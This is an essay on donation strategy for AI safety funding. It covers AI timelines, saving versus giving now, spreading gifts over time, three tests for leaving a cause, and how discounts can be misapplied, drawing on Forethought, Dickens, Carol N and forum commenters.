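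A donor also has to consider how much difference the work would make in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of work aimed at one of these worlds is

probability of that world × reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover.

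MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the last factor is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Removing one percentage point of risk in the 2035 world therefore does as much good as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. If the 2035 world is also twice as likely, the figure is 2.6 to 3 points.

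MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet the lower figure, because so few people would have time to help in 2027. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, since organisations need time to use large sums well, and they advise people trying to improve the future in other ways to plan for even later dates. They concede that making the same estimates on another day could easily have reversed their ranking of the worlds by value, so the method of multiplying the estimates is more useful than the estimates themselves.

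### Saving the money

A donor can wait by investing the money and giving it away later. This is better than giving now if

growth of the savings × chance that the money isn't too late × what a dollar does then, compared with now

is greater than 1. Suppose first that a dollar does as much good later as it does now.

| Growth of the savings | Chance of being too late at which saving only matches giving now |
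|---|---|
| 1.63 times (5% a year for ten years) | 39% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The last two rows show the returns that MacAskill and Tom Davidson consider plausible in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. They argue that donors should spend most of their money during that period, when AI workers could do the jobs that organisations now struggle to fill. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) also discusses this idea.

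They recognise that savers' values may change, that new money may crowd out theirs, and that the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill mainly worries that giving well may depend on lessons people can learn only through years of experience, and that adding more AI workers could not speed this up.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill would have a large donor give perhaps 5% of the present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30% to 50%. Future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as the saver's. In Carol N's example, a donor's $1 billion is half of this year's funding. If it grows to $10 billion while total giving grows to $1 trillion a year, it becomes 1% of the total. If a donor's influence depends on their share of the funding, the saved money does a fiftieth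 as much good as it would have done this year.

There is good reason to expect a large increase in funding, though its size and timing are uncertain. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors who give before then face less competition, but the organisations they fund may also be less able to use the money.

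High past returns are poor evidence of high future returns. When a commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) suggested expecting 50% to 100% a year from funds that invest in AI, Dickens replied that other investors can see the same record and have probably already bid up the prices. He normally assumes 5% a year after inflation. Savers also risk a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A 10% chance of such a crash would cut the expected value of the savings by only 8%, but the crash would hit most of the field's funders at once.

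Savings are worth nothing if AI kills everyone before the donor spends them. If that happened at the end of 2029, 95% of the money would be unspent under MacAskill's plan and 50% to 70% under Carol N's. A commenter on Carol N's post quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks saving is a mistake even if humanity survives, because funding will then be plentiful and the best opportunities gone. Carol N replied that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value, so he sees much left to influence. The choice depends partly on whether the donor mainly wants to prevent extinction or to improve the future if humanity survives. Mowshowitz's objection is more relevant to the example programme, which only prevents extinction.

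### Spreading the money out

Giving a little each year is a compromise between spending at once and saving. Dickens would like to give equal amounts each year until AI makes his money irrelevant, but doesn't know when that will be. If five years and ten years were equally likely, he would spread half his money over five years and the other half over ten. That means giving 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five.

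The table compares this with simpler plans, leaving out investment growth.

| Plan | Spent if the danger comes after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gifts over 5 years | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Dickens's mixture | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| Equal gifts over 10 years | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Save everything until year 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fastest plan leaves nothing for the second five years, when the donor may know more. In Dickens's model, a donor facing a median wait of seven years and a full range of possible dates should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

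Earlier models recommended slower spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* suggested spending about 3% of capital a year as the median date for advanced AI approached. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended at least 5% a year, and in some cases 35%, when funders were spending at most 3%. In most cases, its best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest, so a donor doesn't need to find the exact best rate.

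Donors who save mainly to learn more need to consider that if every donor waits for better evidence, nobody will pay for the projects that would produce it. Carol N points out that giving now lets donors see what works and gives new organisations time to become established. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that recruits need time before they can do useful work, and that organisations may need years to earn policymakers' trust.

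Spreading money across different approaches is another kind of hedge. It raises the expected value only if each approach does less good per dollar as it grows, or if the approaches help one another. Suppose one approach is five times as good as each of nine others at the same level of funding, and doubling an approach's funding always adds the same amount of good. The best division of the whole budget then gives the top approach 5/14, or 36%, and each of the others 7%. If the top approach already receives $1 billion and is still the best place for the next dollar, an extra $10 million lowers the value of a further dollar there by only about 1%. A donor with $10 million can therefore give it all to that approach and leave the spreading to the field as a whole.

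Ord told Wiblin that he wants people to specialise within a portfolio balanced across time horizons, instead of everyone working on projects that produce results within a year or two. Some of the portfolio will be wasted as a result. If half the money goes to projects that need ten years and the danger comes in seven, that half may achieve nothing.

### Three tests for leaving a cause

A donor has good grounds for leaving a cause only if it meets all three of these tests.

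1. After every adjustment, the best known intervention in the cause does less good per dollar than the alternative.
2. Research that the donor could afford is unlikely to change this before the donor has to choose.
3. The donor has judged the alternative by the same standard, including its long-run effects if the estimate for the cause includes them.

The first test is about the best intervention because a donor doesn't have to fund the average one. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) urged people at AI companies to check whether events had made their projects obsolete and, if so, to move on immediately. In November, it urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. The two recommendations are consistent because someone can leave a project and still work on AI safety.

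With a 1% chance of working, the example programme meets the first test if nothing else in the cause is better. It fails the second if the study in the third row of the earlier table costs less than $3 million. If the study would cost $4 million, or would finish only after the money had to go elsewhere, the donor can move on to the third test.

Someone deciding whether to change careers should also consider what they would lose by leaving. Skills and contacts that would be useless in another field are a reason to stay, though the time already spent in the field is not. Leaving can also be hard to reverse. A donor can fund bed nets this year and return to funding AI safety the next, but a researcher who has been away for five years may have to start again.

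### A published case for leaving AI safety

In the post *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, Johan, a former enthusiast, argues that people who want to do the most good should reconsider working directly on AI safety, because its consequences are too complicated to predict and people disagree about what is good. For example, Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to OpenAI, which Johan says may have increased the danger. Saving humanity could also look terrible to someone who cares mainly about suffering, if humanity went on to spread factory farming through space. Johan suggests diversifying across moral outlooks by working to improve the whole charitable community, or by earning money to give away.

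On the first test, Johan doesn't compare any AI safety project with an alternative, but does argue that even a 10% chance of spreading animal suffering through space could make the value of preventing extinction unclear or very negative. If the other 90% of futures are good, the total falls to zero only if the bad futures are nine times as bad as the good ones are good. Some views about suffering imply that, but it is a large claim. Guillaume, a commenter, replied that on many moral views preventing extinction is good for people alive today and the next few generations, whatever happens later. That would be enough for the example programme if it had a 10% chance of working. But Guillaume wasn't sure that any real intervention reliably reduces the risk, except perhaps carefully building up money and skills, so the first test remains open.

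If Johan's point is only that nobody has reliable estimates, the second test goes against leaving, because missing estimates are a reason to look for them. The commenter Jim raised a harder problem. To believe that AI safety work is good overall, Jim would need evidence that holds up against consequences nobody has thought of. Johan agreed, and thought no evidence could meet that standard. If so, research can't help, but the same standard would also rule out almost every other cause.

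The argument fails the third test. Johan accepted that cluelessness probably extends to most causes, and leaned toward helping family or local animals, where the chain of effects is shorter. But Johan pointed out that helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could also contribute to a disaster much later. He had no answer to this. The recommended careers have the same problem. Johan thought recruiting people to work on AI might be riskier than other safety work, because the recruits would act on limited information.

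Jim also found an inconsistency in the case for diversifying. If AI safety is slightly good in expectation, it can belong in a varied portfolio. If we are clueless about it, we have no reason to give weight to it or its opposite. Johan agreed that in that case AI safety should get no weight, even from the community as a whole. Another commenter, Jan, objected that diversifying makes sense for large funders but not for individuals, whose efforts are too small to use up the best opportunities. Mo Putera answered that Johan's reason for diversifying was doubt about which moral view is right, not diminishing returns. That doubt could justify a compromise between moral views, but doesn't show that AI safety deserves a smaller share than it has.

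One commenter went too far in the other direction, arguing that with stakes this large, it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were best, so anyone who rejects reducing the risk should ask why they don't try to increase it. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the expected value at exactly zero, but not to someone who is clueless, because they have no more reason to increase the risk than to reduce it. The same commenter asked what the point of other charity was if the world might end in a few years. Bed nets would still be well worth buying if there were a 10% chance that everyone dies soon, because they would save about 10% fewer people for long, which raises the cost of a lasting life saved from $5,000 to about $5,600.

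### Signs of a misused discount

Johan's argument applies a doubt to one cause but not to its rival, which is a common sign of a misused discount. Suppose a donor cuts the example programme's value to a tenth because it might have unforeseen effects. Its cost rises from $1,250 to $12,500 a life, so the donor prefers nets at $5,000. If the donor applied the same discount to nets, they would cost $50,000 a life, and the programme would still be four times as good. A donor may discount the programme more heavily than nets, but needs a reason specific to the programme.

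Counting the same doubt twice is harder to notice, because the doubt is often worded differently the second time. The programme's 10% chance of working already allows for the possibility that somebody else will do the work. If a donor halves it because "somebody else will probably do this", and halves it again because "the field is getting crowded", it falls to 2.5%, and the programme only matches the alternative. Short timelines can lead to the same mistake. A five-year project that keeps 80% of its value because AI may arrive first would keep only 64% if the donor also included the arrival of AI in the uncertainty discount rate. Writing down which events each discount covers makes the overlap easier to see.

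Some people reach a conclusion first and then choose the discounts that support it. A critic might reject the programme because its chance of working is only 2%, then see evidence that the chance is 10% and object that it could backfire. The new objection may be correct, but if one appears each time the estimate improves, the critic's decision doesn't depend on the estimate. Supporters do the same when they count only living people until the programme looks worse than the alternative, and then add future generations. A donor can guard against both by deciding, before looking at the estimate, who counts, which discounts apply and what result would change the decision.
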